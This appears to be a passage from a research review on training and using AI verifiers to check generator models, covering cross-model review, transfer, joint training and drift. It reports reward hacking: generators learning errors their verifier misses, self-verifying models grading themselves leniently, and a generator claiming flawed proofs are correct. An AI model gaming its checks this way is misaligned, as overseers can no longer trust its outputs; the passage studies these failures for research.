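An outside model may raise false alarms about things its training didn't cover. Song used keywords to sort the 1,995 false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers, and attributed 187 of them (9.4%) to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer marked a feature or tool as nonexistent when the generator's training had covered it. This could happen often with new software if the reviewer's training data is older than the generator's.

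The reviewers' severity ratings were only a rough guide to which complaints to ignore. Outside reviewers rated 54.7% of their false alarms as major or critical, compared with 28.2% for Claude's reviews of its own texts. They also gave these ratings to a larger share of the planted errors they found (70.0% against 54.5%). Some of the false alarms may have been real problems in the original texts, so the true rate of serious false alarms could be lower.

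An unclear prompt can lead even a good reviewer to flag correct work. When Dong's prompt for the scientific programs opened with the whole problem instead of the step to check, Terra flagged 68.7% of the correct steps, almost twice as many as with the clearer prompt. In some cases, the stated reason was that the step didn't solve the whole problem.

Review by a second model also takes time and money. In the programming experiment, GPT-5.5 alone took 38.5 seconds and cost $0.19 per task. Reviewing its own code raised this to 67.9 seconds and $0.31, and having Claude review it raised it to 112.4 seconds and $0.44. Claude alone took 86.2 seconds and cost $0.23, and it solved slightly more tasks than GPT-5.5 did with Claude's review.

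## Should a verifier be trained on the mistakes of the model it will check?

Developers can also train a verifier to catch the errors that a generator misses in its own work. Training on the generator's own solutions shows the verifier the mistakes it will have to find. In the most direct comparison so far, though, these solutions were barely better training data than another model's, and a mixture of the two separated right from wrong answers best. The source of the labels that mark each solution as right or wrong probably matters more than which model wrote the solutions.

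A verifier can train on a generator's errors whether or not the two models share an origin. For example, a Llama model or a copy of Qwen could train on Qwen's mistakes. Both would see the kind of errors they need to catch, but they would learn to reject them only if the labels were accurate.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 word problems and gets 200 wrong, 80 of them because it counted absent guests twice, as in the gift bag problem. Developers use all 1,000 solutions to train a verifier from an unrelated company. They have another model label the solutions, but that model also tends to count absent guests twice, so it marks those 80 as correct. A verifier that learns these labels perfectly will accept 40% of the generator's errors, even though it trained on the generator's own mistakes and is unrelated to the generator. It would also get a perfect score on new solutions labelled by the same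 model, so the developers might not notice.

If the developers had compared the solutions with an answer key instead, the verifier could have learned to reject double counting, even if it started as a copy of the generator. We expect this to work better for habitual mistakes than for mistakes about isolated facts. A verifier can learn from a label that one treaty date is wrong, but that doesn't help it check the date of another treaty.

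### How developers train a verifier

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. One or more generators each produce several solutions to every problem.
2. Someone or something labels each solution as right or wrong.
3. The developers remove unusable solutions and balance the number of right and wrong ones, so that the verifier can't do well by always giving the same verdict.
4. The verifier trains to predict the labels.
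5. The developers test it on new problems, ideally with solutions from the generator it will check.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) carried out step 4 by training a model to read a coding agent's whole attempt at a task and answer YES or NO. Its score for an attempt is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which they have the verifier write out a judgement and reward it if its verdict matches the label.

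A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so its training data needs a label for each step. People can provide these labels, as they did for PRM800K, a public set of labelled solutions to maths problems. A cheaper method, used for the verifier Math-Shepherd, estimates how likely each step is to lead to the right final answer. If a model continues from a step eight times and reaches the right answer in six, the step's label is 0.75. These labels depend partly on the model that writes the continuations. If that model tends to repeat a mistake, a sound step before the mistake will get a low label.

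Reference answers are easy to use as labels, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for errors in model-written maths solutions for *ProcessBench*. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest competition problems. A verifier trained only on final-answer labels would learn to accept these flawed solutions.

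Human labels can capture such errors, but collecting them is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed on its first error, which led them to discard about 30% of solutions. Even with doctoral-level training, the experts hesitated over competition problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions.

For code, developers can label solutions by running tests. Shum and colleagues did this but warn that tests from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem the agent had to fix. Labels from another model are the cheapest, but they can reflect that model's blind spots.

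### Does a verifier trained on one generator work on another?

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested several process reward models as verifiers for generators from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 lines. In some tests, the verifier scored partial solutions after each step, and the generator continued only the best ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, this method did worse than a majority vote among the generator's answers when the verifier was Math-Shepherd or either of two called RLHFlow. It did well with verifiers from Qwen and Skywork. Liu and colleagues conclude that these verifiers don't transfer easily between generators.

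The two RLHFlow verifiers started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model whose solutions they were checking, but they had trained on solutions from Mistral and DeepSeek models. Starting from the same model as the generator didn't make them good at judging its solutions. The Qwen verifiers had trained on solutions from Qwen models and still did well with Llama's, so a verifier can do well without training on the generator's own solutions. None of the verifiers had trained on Llama 3.1's solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would have helped.

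Some failures involved superficial features of the solutions, such as length. The RLHFlow verifier trained on Mistral's solutions gave high scores to short answers, which led the search to wrong ones. Its training solutions averaged 237 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 333 for the other RLHFlow verifier.

ProcessBench tests transfer more broadly, with 3,400 solutions from 12 Qwen and Llama models. The verifier must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none, and its score combines its accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists these average scores, out of 100:

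| Verifier | Average score |
|---|---|
| RLHFlow, trained on DeepSeek's solutions | 26.6 |
| RLHFlow, trained on Mistral's solutions | 28.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt and no special training | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
| o1-mini, with a prompt and no special training | 87.9 |

The Qwen verifier was trained on solutions from Qwen models, which resemble some of the 12 generators, while Math-Shepherd was trained on a Mistral model's solutions. This difference could explain some of the gap, but the Qwen verifier also had a different base model and over three times as many training examples. Matching the training data to the generators is also unlikely to matter most, because the two general-purpose models did well without any training on these generators' errors.

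Zheng and colleagues' own verifier suggests that the labels matter a lot. They trained it on PRM800K, which has human labels but solutions from only one generator. On the 12 new generators, it still did better than the five existing process reward models they tested. Liu and colleagues think the base model may explain why this verifier generalises so well. But one of the Skywork verifiers had the same base model and did worse, so the base model can't be the whole explanation.

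#### The same verifier with different training data

Shum and colleagues varied only the source of the solutions the verifier trained on. The generators were Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, and the verifier was another Qwen3 model. One version of the verifier trained on solutions from the generator it would check, one on solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, and one on both. All three versions trained on labels from tests. Each version then chose among 32 attempts at each of 500 real software problems. The table also gives the AUROC of the verifier's scores.

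| Training solutions | AUROC, Flash | Problems solved, Flash | AUROC, Max | Problems solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the generator | 0.785 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 71.0% |
| From Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 70.6% |
| From both | 0.804 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 70.2% |

With a verifier trained on matched data, each generator solved 0.4 percentage points more problems than with one trained on Claude's solutions, a difference of two problems out of 500. Training on the mixture gave the best AUROC for both generators, but Max solved slightly fewer problems with it. Matching improved calibration (how well the scores correspond to the real chance of success) for Max and worsened it for Flash.

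*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), an earlier paper on the same kind of task, also found that a mixture of the generator's own solutions and another model's worked best. The other model's solutions may help because they show the verifier kinds of success and failure that the generator rarely produces.

These results don't rule out a larger benefit from matching. Every verifier in the table was a Qwen model, so we can't tell whether an unrelated verifier would have gained more from seeing Qwen's errors. The researchers also didn't report false acceptance rates, so matching could have reduced false acceptances while increasing false rejections.

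### Learning to check one's own solutions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training small models to check their own solutions helped, though such training might not help if a model's blind spot comes from a lack of knowledge. They trained 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. At each training step, the current version of the model solved a batch, a program compared its answers with the reference answers, and the model then judged some of its own solutions. It got a reward for correct verdicts but not for solving the problems.

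The models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions. Training a model only to solve problems produced no such improvement. Chen and colleagues plot the gains for the smallest model. To test transfer, they had all three models judge solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve problems | Trained to check its own solutions |
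|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training on their own solutions therefore also helped the models judge another model's solutions, though the smallest model gained much more. For the largest, training to solve problems worked almost as well. The model being judged was also a Qwen model, retrained by DeepSeek, so it may share errors with the models that judged it. Some of the gain could also come from the models judging more strictly.

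The training may also have missed the model's most consistent errors. Chen and colleagues removed every problem on which all of the model's sampled answers were wrong, because they considered such problems too hard to be useful. But a model is most likely to repeat its mistake on these problems when it checks its work. The method might therefore teach a model to catch its occasional errors but not its consistent ones.

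The experiment didn't include a verifier trained on another model's solutions, so it can't show that a model has to train on its own. *V1* (2026) comes closer by comparing fresh solutions with old ones. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to write code and to compare pairs of its solutions, with labels from running the code. In one version, the model checked solutions it had just written, and in the other, it checked solutions it had written before training. The fresh solutions led to better results on all three sets of coding problems. This suggests that a verifier can go out of date as its generator improves, because the generator stops making its old mistakes and makes new ones.

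### Training generator and verifier together

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) went further and used the verifier to train the generator. Mathematical proofs are hard to check automatically because they often have no final answer to compare with a reference. Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier was then trained to predict these scores and list the problems in each proof. A separate model checked whether those problems were real, because the verifier could otherwise earn full reward by inventing a flaw in a proof it correctly scored as bad.

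The generator started as a copy of the verifier, and its reward depended on the verifier's score for its proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore gave it a reward for honest self-assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

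When its response is in the required format, a generator gets 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate assessment, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose flaws it correctly explains, and nothing for a worthless proof that it calls perfect.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues used the models themselves instead of mathematicians to label the proofs. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and other checks confirmed or dismissed the problems it reported. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof got the label 1.

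Repeated checking works well if the verifier sometimes notices the error. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of spotting the flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. If the chance is 0.1%, they will all miss it 94% of the time, and if the verifier never notices the flaw, no number of analyses will help. If every analysis misses the flaw, the proof gets the label 1, which teaches the verifier to accept it.

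Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. They also had experts assess the final model's best proofs for three competitions. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. So, at least on these problems, the process didn't end in proofs that only the verifier accepted.

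Another of their comparisons, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 reportedly beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 proof problems, is less convincing because the researchers used their own verifier to score the proofs. Only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier.

### Rewarding errors that the verifier misses

Training a generator on a verifier's verdicts can make the errors that the verifier misses more common. Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are correct, 30% contain errors that the verifier catches, and 10% contain errors that it never catches. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the frequency of accepted answers relative to rejected ones.

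| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Errors the verifier catches | Errors it misses | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 71% | 18% | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | 81% | 5% | 14% | 73% |
| Many | 86% | 0% | 14% | 100% |

After training against a fixed verifier, the generator has improved, but the verifier accepts every error the generator still makes, so the errors in an on-policy pool have shifted towards those the verifier misses. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, the errors it always accepts earn more reward on average than correct answers do, and eventually replace them.

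In this example there are always six correct answers for every missed error. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) calls this inheritance. In amplification, training makes wrongly accepted answers more common than inheritance would predict. Real models can amplify errors because the same weights handle every question, so rewarding a mistake on one question can encourage it on others. When the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model, amplification disappeared.

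*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and science questions. A verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward depended on how many the answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

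| Verifier | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward kept rising while the panel's assessment levelled off. On a separate set of medical questions, the model's performance peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of what it had gained. Medical training with 14- and 32-billion-parameter generators gave similar results.

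The generator and GPT-4o-mini came from different companies, so this drift doesn't require a shared origin. It also differs from the own-error effect, because the generator learned to produce answers that this verifier wrongly accepted, whether or not the generator would have missed the same mistakes itself. The panel isn't a perfect standard, since its three models may share errors. But because all three had to reject a criterion, the figures probably understate how often the verifier was wrong.

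A verifier might still do worse if it shares an origin with the generator. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate verifiers on the generator's answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same company as the generator, wrongly credited 37% of all medical criteria, compared with 10% for GPT-4o-mini. But every answer came from the same generator, so this Qwen model may be just as lenient with other models' answers.

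#### When the verifier changes too

A model that judges its own answers during training can also raise its reward by judging more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that a generator with a separate verifier has to change its answers to get a higher reward, but if the generator and verifier share weights, training can instead raise the scores of answers the model already gives. The paper reports that self-verification made models worse at their tasks unless training included something to stabilise it.

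*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two rewards that need no outside labels. Rewarding a model for its confidence led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers helped only a small Qwen model that specialised in maths. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can still give useful training when they are wrong on many questions, as long as their errors don't push the model in a common direction. This condition is most likely to fail when the model has blind spots that affect many questions.

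Some developers of image generators keep the judge's weights fixed, as *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes. This stops the judge from becoming more lenient, but the generator can still learn to make errors that the judge already misses.

### Do outside labels break the loop?

Reference answers and tests don't depend on either model's judgment, so a mistake that both the generator and the verifier miss can still get a low reward. Shum and colleagues show how this can work even when the two models are closely related. Their generator and verifier both started from one Qwen3 model, but the verifier had trained on labels from tests. On four other sets of tasks, the generator did about as well when rewarded only with the verifier's scores as when rewarded only with test results (20.4% with verifier scores against 20.0% with test results on one set, and 33.0% against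 33.3% on another).

The generator did best with feedback from both the tests and the verifier, solving 54.8% of the main set of 500 problems, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. An attempt that passed the tests got 1 point plus the verifier's score, which ranged from 0 to 1, while a completed attempt that failed them got only the verifier's score. A failed attempt could therefore never earn more than a successful one.

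A verifier can be good at choosing between finished answers and still be unsafe to train against. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved the choice among attempts by almost the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points). Training was steady with one but collapsed with the other, which was worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones across the whole range and had less well calibrated scores.

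Overall error rates can be just as misleading. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that different patterns of verifier error could slow, stall or ruin training, and that the error rate was a poor guide to which would happen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, explains that a flaw matters only if the generator comes across it. In one case, a flaw triggered by the word "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage. Blind spots that a verifier shares with its generator are especially likely to cause trouble, because the generator already makes the errors that the verifier misses.

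Outside labels don't prevent every failure. In *V1*, running the code determined whether solutions were correct, but the model, which also had to check the solutions, could still collapse into writing empty ones because they were very easy to check. The researchers avoided this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution. Tests and answer keys also have gaps that a generator can learn to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger verifier, judges who didn't see the list of criteria preferred the model's answers from before training. The trained model covered more of the listed points but was less accurate and less concise.
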